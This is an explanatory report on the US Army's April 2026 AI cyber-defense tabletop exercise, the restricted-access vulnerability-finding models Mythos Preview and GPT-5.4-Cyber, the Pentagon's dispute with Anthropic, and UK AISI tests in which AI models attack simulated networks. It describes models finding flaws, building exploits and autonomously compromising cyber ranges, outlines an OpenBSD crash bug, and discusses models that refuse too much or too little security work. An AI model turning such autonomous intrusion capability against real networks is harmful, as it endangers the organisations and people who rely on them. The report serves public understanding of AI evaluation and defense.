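# The US Army's April 2026 AI cyber defense exercise with technology companies

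## What was the exercise, and who took part?

AI TTX 2.0 was a half-day exercise that the US Army held at the Pentagon on Monday, 27 April 2026, with 14 senior executives from technology companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. "TTX" is military shorthand for a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion of a made-up crisis, and "2.0" means this was the Army's second on artificial intelligence. The executives and a group of military leaders discussed how to defend the Army's computer networks if an adversary used AI to attack them during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027.

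Most of the basic facts come from the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), a 4 May press release. The Office of the Principal Cyber Advisor, which advises the secretary of the Army, hosted the exercise. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit think tank, designed and moderated it. US Cyber Command, Army Cyber Command and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point were partners.

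The Army wanted to bring AI agents into its cyber defenses sooner. Officials told reporters two days after the event that it was not about offensive uses, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*. Much of the discussion was about how newer AI models speed up the search for software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had worried Washington for this reason, had come out earlier that month.

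### Terms

In a tabletop exercise, participants hear a scenario and say how they would respond, without anyone attacking a real or simulated network. Breaking Defense (2026), a trade news site, similarly explained that no physical assets came into play in another Army tabletop, at Fort Bragg. There, the Army and 14 outside partners, from federal agencies to utility companies, imagined that an airborne corps had to deploy quickly during several emergencies around its base. Hackers had broken into industrial control systems and caused an E. coli outbreak, drones carrying explosives were striking electric stations on the post, and someone had accidentally hit a fiber-optic line, which hampered command. A tabletop lets participants practice responding to events like these, which no commander could stage.

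An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question with text and stops, an agent can run commands. For example, a defender might tell an agent to find out why a server is sending data abroad. The AI model picks a command, the surrounding software runs it, and the model reads the output and picks the next command, until it has an answer or gets stuck. An attacker can use the same loop to probe a network, read the error messages and try something else. "Agentic AI" is the usual name for such systems.

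A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that an attacker can use. Examples are a login page that lets in anyone who types a certain string of characters and a router that still has its factory password. A patch is a change to the software, usually issued by its maker, that removes such a flaw. Attackers can still use the flaw on any machine where the patch has not been installed, and large organizations tend to test patches before installing them because a patch can break other programs. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the maker has not yet had time to fix, so there is no patch.

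Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, discussed this delay with reporters after the exercise. He argued that AI tools working with little human oversight can find and attack vulnerabilities faster than people can close them, so telling somebody to "patch faster" is no longer realistic. His remarks appear in Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the most detailed press account of how the session ran.

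### Who was there

Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, hosted the exercise. He advises the secretary of the Army and the Army chief of staff on cyber matters, including readiness, budget, capabilities and strategy, according to *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics. He does not command cyber troops, but he certifies the Army's cyber budget (Breaking Defense, *Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says*, 2026), which gives his advice some weight.

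The people who would have to work with any new tools work in Eubank's organization, U.S. Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER). ARCYBER describes its mission as cyberspace operations, electromagnetic warfare and information operations. This means it runs and defends the Army's networks, attacks opponents' networks, contests the use of radio and other signals, and tries to influence what opponents know and believe.

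US Cyber Command directs military cyber operations for all the services. Its commander, General Joshua Rudd, had only recently taken the post. The exercise took place one day before the date on his written statement about the command to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026). In it, Rudd also speaks for the Cyber Mission Force, the teams of specialists that the services supply for these operations. The Army Cyber Institute, the third partner, is a research center at the US Military Academy.

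Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, the service's civilian head, gave the opening remarks. Brent Ingraham, the assistant secretary for acquisition, logistics and technology, also spoke with the executives. His office oversees Army purchasing, and the Army had invited the companies partly to learn what it could buy.

The SCSP is a policy organization outside the military chain of command. Waterman (2025), in *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach*, describes it as a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Ylli Bajraktari, its president and chief executive, took part in the session. Accounts of its role differ slightly. The U.S. Army credits the SCSP with "design and moderation support", while Axios reported that it designed and conducted the scenario. Breaking Defense misnamed the organization the "Strategic Competitive Studies Project".

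The Army named six of the companies in its release. Axios had already published a longer list of twelve:

- Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest commercial cloud computing services, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT
- CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks, Darktrace and Wiz, which sell security products for computers, networks and cloud systems
- Veria Labs, a young company that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities
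- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does much of its business with the US government
- Mattermost Federal, the government arm of a company that makes messaging software for teams

Two more participants asked officials not to name them. Anthropic is not among the twelve named participants, and the Pentagon had by then designated it a supply chain risk, but it could still be one of the two unnamed participants.

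The total of 14 companies is fairly secure. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) gives 15, paraphrasing a talk that Pugh gave on 19 August at a conference in Augusta, Georgia. But AFCEA, which ran the conference, directly quotes Pugh as saying 14 on the same day. The Army's release and the press reports from the week of the exercise also give 14. The 15 is most likely a slip, perhaps a mix-up with the Army's first AI exercise, which about 15 chief executives attended.

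### The scenario and the two problems

The participants had to imagine that it was 2027 and that a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had escalated into a cyber war against US military networks. Breaking Defense reported the year; the Army wrote only of "a future Indo-Pacific crisis" in its release. Neither the Army nor Pugh named the adversary in the release or in his published remarks to reporters.

Pugh told reporters that this adversary was using AI to launch "salvo after salvo" of attacks, which adapted to the Army's defenses, arguably faster than a human defender could keep up with. When defenders notice an ordinary intrusion, they can block the address it comes from, shut the stolen account and look for anything the intruder left behind. The intruder then needs time to find another way in, which gives the defenders time to catch up. In the scenario they had no such pause, because each salvo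 already accounted for what they had just done.

In August Pugh described the scenario somewhat differently, with an adversary "leveraging thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at us simultaneously", as quoted by AFCEA. The April description stresses the attacks' speed and adaptation, while the August one stresses their number. An attacker could well combine these, but they strain the defense in different ways. Thousands of simultaneous attacks would swamp the analysts who read the alerts, even if each attack were crude, whereas even a few adaptive attacks would defeat fixed blocking rules. It is hard to tell from the public accounts which problem the executives spent more time on.

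The Army gave the companies two problems. One was to develop AI agents that would improve cyber defense across all its networks. Pugh told reporters that week that he thought the Army was already good at using AI to detect intrusions. He now wanted agents that could also respond to them.

The other was the condition of the networks. The U.S. Army listed "heterogeneous networks, legacy systems and uneven modernization" as sources of vulnerability. Heterogeneous networks contain many kinds of equipment and software, so a defensive tool built for one part may not work on another. Legacy systems are old ones still in use, and their makers may have stopped issuing patches for them. Uneven modernization means some units have new equipment while others wait, and an intruder who gets in through an old system may be able to move to a newer one.

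This second problem limits any solution to the first. An agent can defend a machine only if it can read the machine's records and act on it, for example by disconnecting it or disabling an account. Modern cloud systems usually allow both. A system from decades ago may have no useful records or remote controls, and even a capable agent would be of little help until somebody replaced the system or connected it to something newer.

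Pugh asked for existing AI tools that the Army could adapt and use on a large scale. "We are not here to develop new requirements from scratch," he said. In military purchasing, a requirement is a formal statement of what a new system must do, and writing one is normally an early step in a process that can take years.

### How the session ran

Breaking Defense describes AI TTX 2.0 as a fairly loose seminar, though press accounts sometimes call it a wargame. Each of the 14 executives suggested ways to handle the imagined conflict, and military officers and officials then asked questions. There were no opposing sides making moves and no umpire working out the results, and the SCSP did not attempt a blow-by-blow simulation.

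If half a day means about four hours, 14 speakers would have had about 17 minutes each, including questions, and less once opening remarks were taken into account. That is enough time to explain an approach and answer a few objections, but hardly enough to show that a product works.

The participants also discussed policy gaps that might keep the Army from adopting AI across the whole service, and which tasks it could eventually automate completely. Many of the executives had "struggled with the same things we struggle with", Eubank said.

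### The first exercise and Project ARIA

Driscoll hosted the Army's first AI tabletop exercise on 16 September 2025. About 15 chief executives attended, and the Army put the combined enterprise value of their companies at more than $15 trillion. (Enterprise value is roughly what it would cost to buy a company outright and take on its debts.) The exercise covered Army operations in general, and the program that followed had little to do with cyber defense.

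That program is Project ARIA, short for Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence, under Deputy Under Secretary of the Army David Fitzgerald. It began with three teams, whose work the U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026) describes:

- Team Gray is building AI agents to automate much of the paperwork in "planning, programming, budgeting and execution", the long process by which the Army turns its plans into budgets and then spends the money.
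- Team Black is building a "model armory". Soldiers tell the system what they need, and it supplies AI tools that will run even where an enemy has disrupted communications.
- Team Yellowstone is working on supplies, starting at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama. Its AI agent is supposed to predict which equipment will need maintenance, so that the parts are there before anything breaks.

*Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA* (Song, 2026) reported on 23 January that the teams had first spent three months writing a plan and a business case. By then, senior leaders had approved the plans and the teams could start building. The Army was already collecting ideas for a second round. Army staff had until 6 February to nominate problems, and each nomination needed a project lead who was a colonel or civilian equivalent. The Army did not publicly announce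 the project's launch until 5 March.

Pugh took this as his model. "We replicated that specifically for cyber," he said in August. By 27 April the ARIA teams had probably been building for only three or four months, and the Army listed their three efforts in its May release without reporting any results. Pugh could copy a way of getting from a meeting with executives to a funded project within months, but it was still unclear whether the tools were any good.

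He made some changes for April. The September guests were chief executives, while the Army described the April guests as senior cybersecurity executives, who are closer to the technical work. The April exercise also had a much narrower subject and added a review of policy gaps. As in 2025, a program followed, this time called Project ARDS (Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems).

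## What were Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber, and could the military use them?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 20 days before the exercise, and OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April. Both AI models can find software vulnerabilities, and both companies limited access to them. The military could apply for OpenAI's model as other defenders did. Anthropic's model was harder to get because the Pentagon had excluded the company from its supply chain in March, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, had it anyway.

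### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. The company's technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without help.

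The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to test them. If it found a flaw, it wrote a report with a demonstration. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

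A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and found dozens of flaws. The most serious was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start, so an attacker could send a starting number about two billion away from the real one. At that distance, the subtraction OpenBSD used to compare numbers overflowed and gave the wrong sign. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

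After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something, such as take control of the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model.

Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox 147 browser that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. It turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway to one in another 29 cases.

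They also tried the models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded each crash from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. With one run at each of about 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. It also found a flaw in a program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on a shared server, but could not build a working exploit.

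Outsiders could check few of these results in April because more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch and Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic hashes of some reports, which are short codes computed from the text. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use its hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. Professional reviewers working for Anthropic examined 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic sends its most serious findings to reviewers first, so the rate could be different for the thousands they had not yet examined.

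The Firefox result is probably the most worrying for the Army. Firefox 148 had already fixed those flaws, so the model was attacking an out-of-date version, much as an intruder would attack an organization that is slow to patch. But in these tests the model worked on one program at a time, with nobody defending it. An attack on an Army network would take many more steps, and independent testers have tried multi-step attacks separately in simulations.

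Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the end. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed millions of random inputs to software to see what breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues also warn that the transition may be "tumultuous", and that attackers could gain the advantage for a while if AI companies release models carelessly.

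For this reason Anthropic decided against a general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven partners, among them Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. (Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes.)

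Five of the partners also took part in the Army's exercise: Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. The military uses some of the same commercial software as everyone else, so it could benefit from the partners' fixes without running Mythos Preview itself.

### GPT-5.4-Cyber

OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber by training an existing model, GPT-5.4, to refuse fewer requests. AI models often turn down security work because a request to find a flaw in a program can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) described GPT-5.4-Cyber as a more permissive version for people whose work the company had reason to trust.

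GPT-5.4-Cyber can also search compiled software for vulnerabilities and hidden malware without the source code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the binary code that a machine runs. The model might therefore help the Army with legacy systems whose makers no longer exist or will not hand over the source code.

OpenAI's announcement included no figures on the flaws GPT-5.4-Cyber had found or the exploits it could build, but it reported that Codex Security, a separate product, had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. In the blog post *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, independent developer Willison (2026) took GPT-5.4-Cyber to be OpenAI's answer to Mythos but called the announcement "difficult to follow". The companies' April announcements do not contain enough information to compare the two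 models' abilities.

OpenAI controlled access to GPT-5.4-Cyber through Trusted Access for Cyber, a program it had started in February. Users verify their identity, for example with a photo of a government ID, and get models that refuse fewer security requests. In April OpenAI set out to expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It reserved that model for the highest tiers, starting with security vendors, organizations and researchers it had vetted.

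OpenAI also warned that it might limit uses it could not see, such as those with "zero data retention", under which it keeps no record of a customer's requests. Such limits could be awkward for a military command, which has good reason not to leave a list of its own vulnerabilities with a company.

Newer models soon overtook both. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, a few days before the exercise. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the cyber version on 7 May, 23 days after GPT-5.4-Cyber came out. By 6 October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to security professionals in three tiers of access and moving the members of Project Glasswing into one of those tiers.

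### The link to the exercise

Axios presented the exercise as part of Washington's scramble to prepare for AI-driven attacks after the two releases, but the Army does not mention either model in its own account. The Army had probably started planning before Anthropic's announcement. It had held its first AI tabletop in September 2025 and had Project ARIA as a template for the follow-up. Twenty days from the announcement would have been short notice for writing a scenario and gathering 14 senior executives.

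The closest official link between the model releases and the exercise is a remark Lt. Gen. Eubank made to reporters two days after the event. "What we thought was probably 12-to-18 months out has arrived today," he said of AI and AI agents. He did not name a model in that remark, and he could have been thinking of several developments. But participants talked at length about newer models, and at least five of the participating companies had access to Mythos Preview. The releases probably affected what people said at the exercise more than the decision to hold it.

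### Who had access

Only a few government agencies had Mythos Preview that spring, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. They included the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and helps protect national security systems, and the Commerce Department's institute for testing AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, did not have it. OpenAI was approaching federal, state and foreign government offices about GPT-5.4-Cyber. It is unclear whether any Army unit had either model on the day of the exercise.

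The White House was negotiating with Anthropic for wider access to Mythos. It was also working on a way around the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, partly so that more agencies could use the model. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, saw the model itself as a danger, and in June he expressed concern about companies releasing "cyber weapons" such as Mythos (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

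### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Until early 2026, Anthropic was one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers. Its Claude models were the first frontier models (the most capable of their time) on classified government networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon signed up Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop uses of AI for national security, as *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported.

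The dispute began over Anthropic's contracts, which barred the military from using Claude to spy on Americans en masse or to run weapons that attack without human intervention. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The government typically reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

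On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site, takes these events from the appeals court's opinion. The deadline was 2 September, so the removal could still have been under way during the exercise. This may help explain how the NSA could have Mythos Preview, although it is odd for an agency to take on a new model from a supplier it is supposed to be dropping.

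The label also barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, as the trade news site MeriTalk explained on 8 April. That day, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the label, so it was in force on 27 April. This made an invitation to Anthropic unlikely. The label does not rule Anthropic out as one of the two unnamed participants, though, because talking to a company at a tabletop exercise is different from buying its products.

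#### Each side's case

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic had refused to allow all lawful uses of Claude, and that it could change Claude's safeguards and weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, and that this raised serious doubts about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, it had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about Claude's part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

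At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argued that a company may decline government business but cannot become part of military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations.

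Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that if the Pentagon did not trust Claude, the department could stop buying it, a milder step that Congress requires agencies to consider first. The company also argued that the Pentagon had given it no advance notice and was punishing it for its public positions on AI safety. Seventeen former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, later supported Anthropic in a brief. They called the stated security risk a pretext and noted that the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before producing a formal justification.

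#### The courts' decisions

Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. A federal judge in California set aside one of them on 27 August. That case also covered an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and a ban on defense contractors doing any business with the company, even outside military work. The judge described the government's evidence as "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

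On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader law from 2018, which defines supply chain risk to include the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this requires no bad motive. On the kill switch, the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not as punishment for its opinions.

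Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, manipulation covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's point about training is a concern for cyber defense. A new version of a model may refuse requests that the old one accepted, even if its maker didn't intend that. If an Army agent suddenly declined to examine malware during an attack, the harm would be about the same whatever the reason. But this risk applies to every company that trains its own models. OpenAI also decides what its models refuse, and it made GPT-5.4-Cyber because refusals were getting in defenders' way. The Pentagon saw Anthropic differently because the company had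 refused the contract term and the Pentagon distrusted it afterward.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the designation stands in the meantime. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

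### Three ways to avoid depending on one supplier

The Pentagon has kept buying from Anthropic's competitors. On 31 August it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). For cyber work, the commands and offices that took part in the exercise or followed it have chosen quite different approaches.

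US Cyber Command wants to be able to replace any model with another. Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, told Axios that the command was building infrastructure for this, which had to work even if operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model". He said he was "zero percent concerned about politics". In 2026 the command had dedicated money for AI programs for the first time and was using some of it to try commercial products.

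The software around an agent sends text to a model and gets text back, so in principle it can switch to a different model fairly easily. But developers adjust their instructions and tools to suit a particular model, and a replacement may make new mistakes or refuse different tasks. The command would have to test each model in advance to be able to switch during a crisis.

An open model also has an advantage over a commercial service because the command can keep its own copy, which the maker cannot change or withdraw. But the copy does not improve by itself, and a model from a rival country may contain behavior that testers miss. Flexible infrastructure also does not give the command the right to use a model that the Pentagon has excluded.

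In August, by contrast, Eubank said that Army Cyber Command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models for the agents it was building, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. He wanted to show that his people could do the work with some support from industry but without the largest companies. He also cited the price of tokens and the lack of AI governance, by which he seems to have meant rules for how the service uses AI. Without such rules, he said, "we're going to price ourselves out of business."

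A rough calculation shows why he might worry. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost up to $20 a run. An agent that used that much computing every hour would cost up to about $175,000 a year, and a thousand such agents would cost up to $175 million. The Army could save a lot by using cheaper models for routine work and not running every agent all the time.

The cheaper models may not be good enough. In the Firefox experiment, Anthropic's best model produced 181 exploits and the one before it produced 2, and an adversary with a frontier model would have a similar advantage in building attacks. But defenders also sort alerts and draft reports, which may not require the best model, and Eubank's choice makes sense for those tasks. It is still a little surprising from a command that met with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft in April to ask for help.

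The Army's information technology office has decided to use frontier models, at first from OpenAI. Its Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October, checks commercial software before it reaches Army networks. Software normally needs an "authority to operate", an official approval that can take months. With Gatekeeper, a company submits its code to an Army platform that runs security tests automatically. The company can find out within minutes what it needs to fix.

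Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reported that the Army planned to add such models to strengthen the existing tools and help decide which flaws to fix first, but had not yet said whose models it would use. On 20 November Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said that the first phase would be with OpenAI in the next quarter, probably between January and March 2027. He wanted to start by working out what the models should check, because ordinary scanners already do much of the job and repeating it would waste tokens. Harper (2026), in *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*, also reported that Chiulli would encourage companies to bring their own API keys, the credentials an AI provider uses to identify and bill a customer. The companies would then pay for the checks themselves, and only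 they would see the records of their code.

Gatekeeper avoids some of the problems that put Eubank off. The Army does not have to pay for every token. The models examine code on the commercial internet before it enters an Army network, so they do not have to run inside the network or make decisions during an attack. But Gatekeeper covers only software that companies submit, so it does not help with the old systems the Army already has.

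Chiulli said the Army would probably open Gatekeeper to other commercial and open-source models after the first phase. The Army seems unlikely to be able to choose Anthropic's while the designation stands. It is less clear whether the designation affects a company that checks its own code with Claude before it has any defense contract, since it restricts what contractors use on defense work.

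## Can AI attack a network faster than people can defend it?

Sometimes it can. In 2026, attackers using an AI tool called ARTEX in some cases took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Many organizations take longer than that to investigate an alert and agree on a response.

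The adversary in the Army's scenario kept adapting its attacks to a military force that was actively defending itself, and there is little public evidence that AI can do this yet. In independent tests, AI models have taken over a well-secured simulated network, but nobody was defending it. Real attacks using AI have mostly relied on weaknesses that a careful organization would have fixed.

### Where people cause delay

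An intrusion has roughly three stages. The attacker first finds a way in, such as a stolen password or an unpatched web server. The attacker then spreads by collecting more passwords, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. Finally, the attacker reaches the target and copies files or shuts something down. Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the companies at the exercise, divides this process into seven stages in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Four of them fall between the first entry and the final objective, so defenders have most of their chances to catch an intruder while the intruder is spreading.

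The defense has stages too. Software raises an alert when it detects something unusual, such as an account logging in from two countries within an hour. An analyst judges whether the activity is an attack. If it is, someone with authority approves a response, and a person or program carries it out by disabling the account or disconnecting the machine.

The alert takes seconds, and the action often does too. Most of the delay comes from judgment and approval. The analyst may have to search several systems to find out whether a strange login came from an employee who was traveling. The officer who approves the response may be asleep, or may want to know what else will stop working if the server goes offline.

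Human attackers are slow as well. They have to read the output of each command, look things up and sleep. An AI agent skips most of these pauses, and one person can run many agents at once. The attacker also doesn't need anyone's approval. AI can speed up a defender's work in the same way, but as long as people have to judge and approve, their speed limits how fast the defense can respond.

### A backlog of alerts

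Suppose, using invented numbers, that an Army network produces 60 alerts an hour that need a person's judgment, and that ten analysts can each handle four an hour. Together they handle 40 an hour, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour and reaches 120 after six hours. If the analysts take alerts in order, an alert that arrives then will wait three hours (120 divided by 40).

Adaptive attacks could make this worse because each change of method may set off more alerts, and analysts need longer to judge unfamiliar ones. The table shows what happens if alerts rise to 80 an hour, if each analyst slows to three an hour, and if both happen at once. In the last two rows, an AI system triages half of the alerts, deciding which are harmless and which are urgent.

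| Situation | Alerts reaching analysts per hour | Alerts they can handle per hour | Backlog after six hours | Wait for the newest alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 120 | 3 hours |
| More alerts | 80 | 40 | 240 | 6 hours |
| Slower judgments | 60 | 30 | 180 | 6 hours |
| Both | 80 | 30 | 300 | 10 hours |
| Starting point, AI handles half | 30 | 40 | 0 | None |
| Both, AI handles half | 40 | 30 | 60 | 2 hours |

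If the Army hired more analysts instead, it would need 15 on every shift to keep up at the starting point and 27 in the worst case. An attacker can add agents much more cheaply.

Automated triage makes mistakes, though. An AI system that handles 30 alerts an hour handles 720 a day. If it wrongly dismisses one in a hundred, people miss about seven real warnings a day. Automated triage can also shift the backlog from sorting alerts to approving responses. Suppose six alerts an hour turn out to be real attacks, and one officer needs 15 minutes to approve each response. The officer can approve only four an hour, so the backlog grows by two every hour, however quickly the AI sorts the alerts.

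The table also doesn't show that alerts become outdated. By the time an analyst opens a three-hour-old alert, the attacker may have switched to another account, in which case blocking the first one achieves little. Against an adaptive attacker like the one in the scenario, the defenders have to finish all four stages before the attacker changes methods.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network with weak defenses and a route to the target that AISI planted. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

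In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. The test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the office systems before reaching that equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of the model soon solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

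AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. This time AISI did not plant a route, so the models had to find one that the builders had overlooked.

AISI reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The quickest run took 5 hours and 18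 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber abilities. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify for that rating if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

Because of a setup error, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had planned, though without any passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an explainer on a news site, reports that AISI compared this to the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence about spreading through a network than about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

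Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use.

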